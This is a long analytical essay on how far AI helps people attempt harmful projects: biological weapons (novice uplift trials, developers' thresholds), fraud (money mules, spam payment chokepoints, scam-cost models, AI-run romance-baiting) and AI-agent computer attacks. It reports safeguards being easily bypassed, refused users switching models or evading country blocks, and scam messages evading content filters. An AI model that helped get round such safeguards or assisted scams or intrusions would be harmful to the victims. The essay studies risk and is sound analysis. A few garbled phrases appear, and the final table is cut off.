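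Both sides also rely heavily on experience, which is an unreliable guide to what beginners can do. Weapons scientists may exaggerate how much depended on them, and people with decades in laboratories may have forgotten how hard it was to start. Expert predictions about the trial were wrong in both directions. The specialists and forecasters consulted about it predicted nearly twice as many successes at the core sequence as the internet group achieved, while the researchers expected growing cells to be much harder than it was.

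### A much larger effect at the computer

The other major experiment of February 2026 kept beginners out of the laboratory altogether. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes how 57 people worked on eight sets of biology questions and problems, some taking up to 13 hours. With the internet alone they were right about 5% of the time, and with AI about 17%. The estimated effect was 4.16-fold, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. (That is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.)

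On a test of troubleshooting in virology, beginners with little or no experience of complex experiments scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while expert virologists scored 22% without AI. The comparison somewhat favors the beginners, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

The models often scored higher alone than beginners did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while beginners who could consult several models scored 25%. About half of the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The participants had access to much of the knowledge they needed but failed to use it, which may also have happened in the laboratory trial.

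AI made no clear difference on a long virology problem, where people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given everybody the published paper that the problem came from, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, AI helped elsewhere partly by finding the right source, which is valuable to a beginner but of very little use to someone who already has it. 1a3orn's substitution principle would predict this. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

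The study also suggests that knowledge gating was weak in 2025. About 90% of the participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The laboratory trial provides no evidence either way, because its filters were off.

The two experiments measured different things, so their results don't together show that AI quadruples a beginner's ability at a desk and does nothing for it at a laboratory bench. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Batalis proposes asking of any AI safety test what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. One experiment measured correct answers, and the other measured physical products such as living cells. One headline effect is a ratio of odds, and the other is a ratio of success rates. The starting points also differed, since beginners with the internet alone got 5% of the answers right,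 while 55% of the beginners in the laboratory managed to grow cells.

The participants also differed. Of the 57 people at computers, 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and some participants had practised writing prompts. Those who could program tackled the coding problems, including one on DNA design that produced the study's largest gain, from 17% to 78%. In the laboratory, models of the same generation gave beginners poor advice about planning work with DNA. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that even at a computer, uplift depends heavily on who is asking and how they ask.

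*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that nobody should compare uplift estimates from such different studies directly. It recommends measuring separately how much AI helps with finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. A single experiment that measured all five in the same people would show where in a project the advantage disappears. Together, the two studies support only the conclusion that the AI of mid-2025 clearly improved beginners' answers and may have improved their laboratory work somewhat.

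### How developers judge the risk

AI companies can't wait for a perfect trial before they release a model. The leading developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the wording that three of them use for biology. The wording shows that these companies disagree about what prevents misuse.

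Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of rare experts, which Anthropic calls "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". 1a3orn, by contrast, suspected that the main obstacle was somewhere in production or testing.

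A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Chatbots were not yet common then, so the comparison resembles the one between the two groups in Hong and colleagues' trial. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether help to people with low to medium resources would add to the expected harm on a severe scale. This definition in effect includes the blocker principle, so a model that gave a novice excellent advice could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's if a lack of materials still stopped the novice.

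The companies often classify a model as risky before they are sure that it is. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached its lower threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" while saying that it had no definitive evidence. Participants in the laboratory trial used Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for the last weeks. Their results gave no clear sign that these models were dangerous when used by beginners, but a trial with nine successes could easily have missed an effect large enough to worry a company.

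The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by independent experts with the backing of some thirty governments, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The report also says that assessing how far material barriers hold novices back is still difficult. The trial did not answer this question because it gave participants a free laboratory.

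By September 2026 Anthropic was more definite about the lower threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones, because the model shares several weaknesses with Mythos 5.1 that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 earlier that month, "with some uncertainty". In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

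These verdicts depend heavily on the wording of the thresholds. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that even the lower threshold was hard to apply with confidence. It also admitted that on a literal reading of the higher threshold, "many models already" gave significant help, and said that this was not the risk it had meant to describe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons. The old wording was vague, since a search engine also gives significant help to somebody who knows what to look for, though changing a threshold that models have arguably crossed invites suspicion.

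Anterola and colleagues tried to replace such wording with a common numerical threshold, based on the expected harm that a model adds. They produced illustrative figures for computer attacks but decided that the evidence on biology was too thin for any figure. That judgment fits the experiments, since the estimated effect of AI help in the main laboratory trial ranges from slightly reducing success to more than doubling it, and the trial covers models that are no longer leading.

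### Beginners or equipped scientists

Both experiments and the lower thresholds concern novices, but in 2026 Anthropic worried most about professionals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the safeguards on its 2025 models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, because tests showed that those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic no longer thinks such safeguards are enough for its current models. In September it published five cases in which researchers had used Claude for biological work that could also support weapons development.

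The cases contain no proof of a weapons programme. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Anthropic calls those involved "working scientists" and does not assert that they intended harm. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz points out that the same research can serve civilian, defensive or offensive purposes, and that armed forces study diseases to protect their own troops. Some of the scientists had evaded the rules that keep Claude out of certain countries. That could be a sign of secrecy, but Koblentz notes that an ambitious researcher might do the same to get the best available tool.

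In two of the five cases, according to Gounder, the scientists wanted help with a funding application. They were using AI to get capital, and sceptics expect a lack of capital to hold harmful projects back. A well-written application doesn't guarantee a grant, and a competent scientist could write one unaided, so the AI's help may have made little difference. But the cases show that knowledge and capital are less separate than sceptics assume, at least for someone whose institution can apply for grants. After Claude refused one of these groups, the group took its request to another company's model with weaker safeguards.

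Gounder also describes Anthropic's separate 30-day search of activity linked to what the company calls "adversarial state institutions". The search found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Neither the search nor the five cases can show whether scientists gain more from AI than beginners do. Anthropic chose notable cases rather than typical ones, and there is no record of how the scientists would have done without Claude.

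There are still good reasons to expect the benefit to vary with expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university training may gain more than a complete novice, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in one field can use AI to move into a neighbouring one, as Aum's virus specialist might have done when the cult worked with bacteria. Experts already in the field mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

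This complicates the earlier result from the production function, in which extra knowledge helps an equipped beginner far more than it helps an expert. The formula assumes that people can absorb any knowledge they are given. In the DNA task, 60 beginners had good equipment and constant access to AI, yet about half followed a plan that could not have worked. Someone with a little training might have noticed the mistake. As models make fewer mistakes, noticing them will matter less, and complete beginners may catch up with people who have some training.

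Organisation matters as well as training. A lone person gains information but still has to do all the physical work, whereas a group can divide that work among people with different skills. Laboratory insiders already have access and know the procedures, so a chatbot's refusal hinders them less. States gain least in proportion to what they already have, though according to the review even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists and advanced equipment.

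The trial is of little use for ranking these groups. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous biology experience changed how much AI helped people to grow cells, but all their participants were beginners, so their experience varied little. Active Site has suggested extending its method to doctoral students. Giving trained people the same laboratory, with and without AI, would directly test whether safeguards designed for novices protect against the users who could do the most with AI's help.

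## Fraud: stolen data, labour and the handling of money

Fraud offers better evidence than the laboratory trials on how much people are held back by a lack of resources other than knowledge. It is common, it leaves a trail of payments, and criminals advertise much of what they buy and sell. Researchers studying fraud in the early 2010s had already reached a version of the sceptics' claim.

### Plentiful passwords, scarce accomplices

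By then thieves were stealing bank passwords in large numbers. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Florêncio and Herley argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that emptying the account is the hard part, and that the password is far from the most important thing a thief needs. Most people had assumed that the password was enough to empty the account.

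The two Microsoft researchers start from a consumer protection rule, Regulation E of the US Federal Reserve, which limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if they report it promptly. Most banks repay everything. If a password were enough to make a transfer that nobody could reverse or trace, a dishonest customer could send their savings to a second account, blame a thief, and collect the same sum again from the bank. Banks can't offer every customer that opportunity, so they must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password. For payments they can't reverse, they generally want the customer to appear in person, show identification and sign.

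A thief with a password can therefore see the money but can't keep it. The usual way round this is a money mule, a person who receives the stolen money in a transfer that the bank can reverse and passes it on in a way that the bank can't. Many mules believe they have taken a real job handling payments.

In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the victim complains, the bank restores the $9,000 and reclaims it from the mule. The mule is then $8,100 worse off, which is the amount the thief gained, so the thief has in effect robbed the mule. If the mule can't pay, the bank bears the loss.

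On this account, the number of mules limits the amount of fraud. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most of them handle only one transfer. At that rate, a year's passwords from the single network above would need about 300,000 mules. The networking company Cisco suggested in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. As in the weakest-link model, stealing more passwords would not increase fraud. Florêncio and Herley conclude in *Phishing and Money Mules* that a small fall in password theft would not reduce fraud, and that the only effective remedy is to make mules harder to recruit.

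Florêncio and Herley also point to the low price of stolen bank credentials, which sellers on underground markets offered for about 5% of the account's balance or less. Such prices make little sense if emptying an account is easy. But these were asking prices, and they knew of no published report of anyone observing a sale. They had also argued in earlier work that cheating was widespread on these markets, which alone would keep prices low, however many mules there were.

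Comparing Fidelity with PayPal gives better evidence. In 2007 Fidelity, an investment firm, managed about $1.3 trillion, while PayPal handled $12 billion in payments. Yet 40% of phishing sites, which trick people into entering their passwords, targeted PayPal. Fidelity and three other giant investment firms together attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks, although Fidelity's customers also logged in with only a username and password. Florêncio and Herley's explanation is that PayPal developed as a way to send money to strangers, while money seldom leaves a Fidelity account.

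Florêncio and Herley limit their argument to US consumers. Regulation E does not protect small businesses, which thieves often target. The paper lists five thefts from businesses and other organisations in which the banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of $5 million, leaving the victims or their banks about $1 million short.

The rule covers only transfers the customer did not authorise, which is a more serious limit today. A scammer who persuades people to send the money themselves doesn't need a password, and the victims seldom get their money back. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) reports on interviews by the Associated Press and the documentary programme Frontline with 58 Americans who had lost money to online scams. Only one had recovered any of it, through a settlement with her bank.

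Persuasion mattered in the older scheme too, since somebody had to talk the mule into the job. The bottleneck that Florêncio and Herley identified was therefore partly the difficulty of persuading enough people, which AI might well ease. But it also arose partly because a mule's account stops being useful once the bank notices the fraud, and persuading mules more effectively doesn't prevent that.

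### Three banks

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) looked for the bottleneck in another business, the sale of goods through spam, by following it from the advertising email to delivery. Over three months the researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, and they placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. This was illegal trade more than fraud. The sellers had good reason to deliver something, because cheated customers complain to their card companies.

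A seller needed a web address, a server, a supplier of goods, a bank to accept card payments and a way to send spam. Most of these were cheap and easy to replace. A web address could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies rented out servers. But arranging a new bank took days or weeks and involved fees and background checks, and few banks would knowingly take on such customers.

Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases that the researchers could trace, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers weighted this figure by the amount of spam, not by sales, and assumed that each seller used the same bank for all its websites. Many people knew how to send spam, but the three banks were a chokepoint because sellers also needed a bank's willingness to deal with them, which is a form of institutional power.

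Still, heavy use of a few banks doesn't prove that the sellers depended on them, because the sellers might have been able to switch easily to others. When Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for another four months, many sellers did change banks, but nearly always to ones already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. This suggests that few banks were willing to handle the sellers' business, though nobody had yet tried to cut the sellers off from all of those banks.

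### Cutting off the payments

The owners of some of the copied brands soon began buying goods from the illegal sellers to find out which bank took the money. They then complained to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked 40 sales programmes over two years that included this campaign. When a payment account had gone out of use, they recorded what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same programme.

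| Next purchase from the same programme | After accounts with no complaint (185) | After accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

A complaint usually made the seller switch banks. Overall, purchases stopped succeeding after 21% of the accounts with complaints and 18% of the others, so complaints seem to have made little difference to whether sellers could take payments at all. For pirated software, however, the figures were 38% and 18%, while for medicines they were 13% and 18%. The numbers are small (the 38% is six accounts out of 16), but they fit what the sellers were telling one another.

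The campaign against pirated software targeted every programme selling it and each new account a programme opened. In late 2011 a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all these programmes had closed, although at least two kept their banks. The pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and the complaints against them were less thorough. Most survived, but a seller who had to leave a bank could forfeit more than $1 million that the bank was holding as security. One pharmacy advertiser complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Some pharmacies began demanding identity documents to keep out investigators, which also frightened off real customers. Another advertiser said that only about 10% of these pharmacies' orders were going through.

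As the crackdown intensified, sellers came to depend on card-processing businesses that specialise in serving counterfeit shops (McCoy, 2016). *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studies the leaked customer database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch.

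These results probably don't carry over to today's investment scams. People buying cheap pills or a petty attack on a website won't go to much trouble to pay, but someone who believes a close friend is showing them how to invest may be willing to open a cryptocurrency account. Fortune describes cryptocurrency, which can be hard to trace to its real owners, as one of the two main things driving up losses, along with AI. Card companies therefore have less control over these scams than they had over spam, though the criminals still have to turn the cryptocurrency into money they can spend.

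### Why scammers put people off

Most fraud also takes labour. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why scammers kept using a story about West African riches that most people found comical. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long exchange that someone has to carry on by hand, and many people who reply will never pay. A far-fetched first message puts off nearly everyone, and the few who still answer are the most likely to send money, so the scammer wastes less time on people who won't.

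Herley turns this into a simple model. Let p be the chance that a particular person will pay, G the scammer's net gain if they do, and C the cost of the effort wasted if they don't. The person is worth pursuing when the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

pG > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(G + C)

If 1% of people would pay and the scammer can't tell which, pursuing everybody is profitable only if the net gain from each person who pays is more than 99 times the cost of pursuing one who doesn't. When conversation is expensive, the scammer has to sort people early and give up on many who would have paid.

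In *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a critic writing for Cognition and Culture objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. The Nigerian story may just be the cheapest option for beginners, most of whom fail, while more skilled scammers earn more with other stories. This is a fair objection to Herley's explanation of why scammers say they are from Nigeria, but it doesn't affect the formula, which would apply equally to the skilled scammers.

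### Cheaper conversation

The formula also shows what happens when AI makes conversation cheaper. The costs in this table are invented.

| Cost of a failed conversation | Chance of success needed if the gain is $2,000 | Gain needed if the chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 9.1% | $19,800 |
| $20 | 1.0% | $1,980 |
| $2 | 0.1% | $198 |
| $0.20 | 0.01% | $19.80 |

At $200 a conversation, the scammer loses money on anyone with less than about a one-in-eleven chance of paying. At $2, someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance is worth pursuing. Cheaper conversation therefore exposes people who are harder to fool, as well as people with little to steal, because a 1% chance of getting a few hundred dollars now covers the cost. Being sceptical or poor protects people less than it did when a scammer's time was more expensive.

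A fall in the cost of conversation can raise the number of victims by a much larger factor. Herley gives a case in which making likely victims ten times rarer cuts the number a scammer finds by a factor of 1,000. A factor of ten comes directly from the smaller pool of victims, and the other factor of 100 comes from the scammer becoming choosier because failures now matter more relative to successes. In the same model, cutting the cost of conversation to a tenth would cancel almost all of that extra choosiness, and the number of victims would rise about a hundredfold. This case is extreme, but it shows why a modest saving on labour could matter a great deal.

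Scammers who could hold conversations with little labour would also have less use for an absurd opening story. They could send a plausible one and talk to everyone who replied, so the public would lose a useful warning sign.

A scammer pays mules and launderers only when a victim pays, so the cost of handling money reduces the gain, G, and leaves C unchanged. If these charges cut the gain from $2,000 to $500 and conversation costs $2, the scammer needs a 0.4% chance of success instead of 0.1%, which is still far below the 9.1% in the first row. Expensive laundering reduces the profit on each victim, but it does much less than expensive conversation to make scammers selective.

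If there is an absolute limit on moving money, so that a gang can process only 1,000 payments a year, a longer list of willing victims won't raise that number, and the gang will just pick richer ones. The model also includes only one scammer. Florêncio and Herley point out that easy crimes attract newcomers, who divide the same pool of money while banks and the public become more careful. If conversation becomes cheap for every scammer at once, the average return may soon fall, although people would receive many more approaches.

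### The romance-baiting study

In romance-baiting, a stranger befriends someone online, builds trust over weeks or months of messages, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

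In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and talked to them. The other 13%, about 40 people, managed the operation, took over the victims when it was time to extract money, laundered the proceeds and ran the technology. The 87% figure may not hold for the whole industry, but insiders from other places also said that low-level staff talked to victims and senior specialists took over at the end.

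Knowledge was plentiful inside the compounds. The gangs gave workers scripts, playbooks and training, and could quickly put people with no experience to work. AI was mainly useful to the gangs as extra labour. All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, typically for translating, polishing and drafting messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle to this was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than the models.

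Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do the talking alone. They enrolled 32 volunteers, of whom 22 finished. For a week, each volunteer exchanged text messages with two strangers, believing that both were human. One was a trained member of university staff and the other was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, models long since replaced. Volunteers trusted the AI partner more, by a margin that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI system persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the staff persuaded 18% (about four).

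That difference of six people shouldn't carry too much weight. The human partners had six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. Nobody risked any money. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment skipped the early stage when most real targets lose interest.

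The experiment does show that an AI system could keep up a false friendship for a week with mostly well-educated adults. Its attentiveness may have been part of its advantage. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described it as a very good listener. A worker managing dozens of chats can't give each person that much attention.

Knowledge gating can do little against romance-baiting scams. The researchers invented 250 romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three companies' content filters. None of the filters correctly identified any of them, because the messages were friendly and contained nothing obviously criminal. One of the filters caught almost 98% of invented tax scams, which use threats and urgent demands. A chatbot that refused every question about how to run a scam could still help a scammer who asked only for a warm reply.

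### Counting the losses

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Fortune calls this a record and a 25% rise on 2024. *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026) puts the rise at 27%. Many victims never report their losses, and the FTC estimates that real losses for 2024 were close to $200 billion, about 16 times the $12.5 billion reported. Because the gap is so large, a change in how willing people are to report fraud could look like a change in fraud itself.

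The official figure for AI fraud is much smaller. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FBI received over 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. Those losses equal about 6% of the FTC's total, but the comparison is rough because the two agencies collect separate reports.

The $893 million figure is almost certainly too low as a measure of how often scammers use AI, because victims can report AI only if they notice it. Volunteers in the romance-baiting experiment occasionally had doubts, but nearly all who did decided that their partner was human. If the 34 insiders are typical, people who lost money to these compounds in 2025 had probably unknowingly read messages written with the help of ChatGPT.

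The figure could instead overstate the harm that AI caused. A scammer who used a chatbot to correct spelling might have taken the money anyway. No complaint form can record what would have happened without the chatbot, so these counts can't measure uplift. The rise in total losses doesn't establish uplift either, because cryptocurrency and the growth of the compounds could also explain the rise.

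Surveys mostly measure concern. Apetrei reports that 53% of businesses in a survey by the data company Experian named AI-generated phishing as an AI-related fraud worry, making it the most common one. Experian sells fraud prevention services, so it has an interest in the subject. In the same survey, 80% of organisations said they were using AI to detect fraud, so defenders also get some of the benefit of AI.

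### Compounds without workers

The compounds are the part of this industry that most resembles a factory. Gressel and colleagues identified over 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Some are purpose-built, with offices and dormitories, and others occupy old casinos or blocks of flats. A site may house several scam companies, each with its own divisions and personnel department, while the site's managers arrange protection from the local authorities. Most of the capital goes into holding and supervising people, whereas the fake investment websites can cost as little as $200.

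Demolishing scam compounds has not ended the fraud. In a 2026 investigation, the Associated Press and Frontline traced $800,000 stolen from a retired American widower to a compound in Myanmar. Local authorities have since demolished much of it, but many of the operations moved and new sites opened immediately. The gangs evidently still had enough money, contacts and experienced managers to start again elsewhere.

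If AI took over the talking, a gang would save the cost of keeping workers and would no longer need dormitories, guards or the traffickers who supply the workers. It would also need less protection from officials, since a few dozen people with laptops are much easier to hide than hundreds of captives. AI could therefore remove a good deal of the capital and organisation that a large scam now requires, as well as most of the staff. Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices and police raids to push gangs towards AI. That would spare many people from forced labour, but it would also let smaller groups attempt a crime that used to need a compound.

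The 40 or so senior people in the Myanmar division would be harder to replace. Insiders said that laundering and the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, are too important to leave to a machine. Their view may be partly habit, and better models could change it. But laundering also requires accounts, people who will exchange cryptocurrency for cash, and criminals who trust each other not to run off with the money.

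Evidence from an underground forum supports this. Sundriyal and colleagues analysed about 373,000 posts and comments, written between 2018 and January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a dark web discussion site. They sorted the communities by stage, from hacking tools to attacks on banks and money laundering. Of 1,102 mentions of AI, 682 came from the hacking community and only eight from the communities on banks and laundering. Those two communities are small, but they also mentioned AI less than a sixth as often per post as the forum as a whole. People may use AI without discussing it, however, and launderers have good reason to be discreet.

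Work on the forum is also specialised. Of 50,761 accounts, 72% took part in only one stage. Only 259 were active in both the banking and laundering communities, compared with about 890 expected from the accounts' general level of activity. Very few people seem to know the whole business, so someone planning a large fraud has to find several kinds of specialist and get them to cooperate.

AI advice might eventually help with laundering as well. Posts about laundering drew more replies than posts about any other stage, perhaps because every case is different and mistakes are expensive. If AI ever becomes important to the day-to-day running of fraud, Sundriyal and colleagues would expect it to appear in laundering first. A chatbot could take over some of the advice that launderers now give one another, but its user would still need an account that a bank was willing to keep open, or someone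 prepared to pay cash for stolen cryptocurrency.

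## Computer attacks: projects that need little capital

Computer attacks are the hardest case for the view that knowledge is not what limits harmful projects. An attacker needs no laboratory, fissile material or compound full of workers. Most of the work is skilled labour, such as writing programs and sorting through stolen files, and AI systems can now do much of it. An attacker can therefore get both the expertise and the labour to apply it from an AI system, for the price of the computing.

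### Advice and agents

When an AI system only gives advice, its user has to understand the answer, act on it, notice when something goes wrong and ask again. Beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial often failed to do this.

An agent is an AI model connected to software that runs its commands. The model uses the result of each command to decide what to do next. This loop can run for hours without anyone watching. Amodei expects powerful systems to complete tasks lasting days or weeks much as a good employee would, asking questions only when necessary.

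That weakens the argument that a wrongdoer still needs people. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 hours of skilled work, 100 for learning and planning and 900 for carrying out the plan. A perfect adviser would cut the total to 900 hours, about five months of full-time work for one person. An agent that also did nine-tenths of the remaining work would cut it to 90 hours, or a little over two weeks. Most of the time saved comes from the wider range of tasks the agent can do, as in Jones's model of research teams. With an agent, the attacker also avoids the choice between secrecy and skilled help that Aum Shinrikyo's leaders faced.

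Mistakes also waste less time on a computer. A beginner growing cells may wait days to find out that a plan was wrong, while a faulty program often fails within seconds, and the agent can then try something else. Because an AI system that is often wrong can still succeed after repeated attempts, the laboratory trials are a poor guide to how much AI helps with computer attacks.

### Attacks that developers have reported

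In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single hacker had used its coding agent to steal data and extort money from organisations in government, health care, emergency services and religion. The hacker demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025). Anthropic concluded that one user could now operate like a criminal team.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers a wider range of attackers. Anthropic says that attacks used to be limited by the supply of working tools for breaking in and the supply of people skilled enough to use them. It argues that AI has closed this "labor and tooling gap" between states and individuals. A political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In most of the operations, AI agents carried out or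 coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken, which requires few people and not much technical skill.

As with its biological cases, Anthropic picked notable exam, and it can see only how people use its own products. Its estimate of what the attackers would have needed without AI is a judgement, because there was no comparison group. The state operator presumably had other resources too. Still, these cases are stronger evidence than the biological ones, because the attackers broke into real victims' systems despite whatever else they lacked.

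Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) were much more sceptical in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. They drew on more than 100 million messages from criminal forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years, and found little sign that AI was helping unskilled people become hackers. Beginners got more use from ready-made programs than from asking a chatbot to write new ones. The people who benefited were mostly skilled already, and they used AI for ordinary programming chores. Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging evidence that the models' safeguards were limiting harm.

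Their explanation is that criminals had solved the skill problem long before chatbots. Since the 2000s, specialists have rented out tools and services to customers who could not have built them, so a lack of knowledge was often not what held beginners back. Learning to hack was also partly social, and newcomers valued the company and sense of belonging as much as the knowledge.

The two accounts can both be right, as the earlier example of 10,000 ill-intentioned people shows. Hughes and colleagues studied the ordinary criminal underground and left out states and serious organised crime, while Anthropic picked out exceptional users. The timing also matters, because Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026 and the evidence changed considerably that autumn.

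### The autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining widely available software, originally designed to test an organisation's defences, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The agency judged that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the AI agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failure at once and cost little to run at scale.

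This fits poorly with 1a3orn's substitution principle, which counts only information, because the agents mainly supplied labour. According to the NCSC, these attackers got little that was new, yet AI-assisted attacks rose markedly. Total attacks may have risen less, since some attackers had probably just switched from older tools.

Figures on software flaws show a similar pattern. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November. A separate count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

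Although the share of flaws exploited held steady at 1.4%, the number exploited seems to have roughly doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222. If attackers had been short of something other than flaws to exploit, as in the weakest-link model, the number would have stayed near 670 and the share would have halved. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports a Google finding that exploitation rose by almost 100%, which is consistent with this growth.

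The inference is tentative. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and their exploitation, warns against dividing one count by the other, since recorded flaws rose partly because more organisations gained the right to register them. Attackers have also had less time to use the newest flaws, and they may have exploited more of them because AI helped with exploiting flaws as well as finding them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in July only about 1% of the flaws discovered by AI had been exploited, and that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws.

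### Computing as capital

Agents reduce the need for staff, but somebody has to pay for the computing. One legitimate research project gives an idea of what the hardest work can cost. HAWK is a method of producing digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine, and its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how one researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness that in effect halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery endangered no one.

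The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and mostly managed a team of AI agents. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use. The result, which specialists had missed for two years, cut the number of steps needed to recover a key for a small version of HAWK from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

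People still had to check the results, and some took more checking than others. The researchers could test the HAWK result by running it. A second discovery, about a weakened version of a widely used encryption method, was impractical to test this way. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was right. A criminal can usually check results more easily, because it is obvious whether a break-in has worked.

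Routine work costs far less. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An average attempt at one of the tasks cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. But about 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and the success rate rose by a roughly constant number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled.

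That pattern limits how much a rich attacker can gain by spending more on one target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $10 buys a 30% chance of success and each doubling of spending adds five percentage points.

| Spending per target | Chance of success | Expected successes from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30% | 30 |
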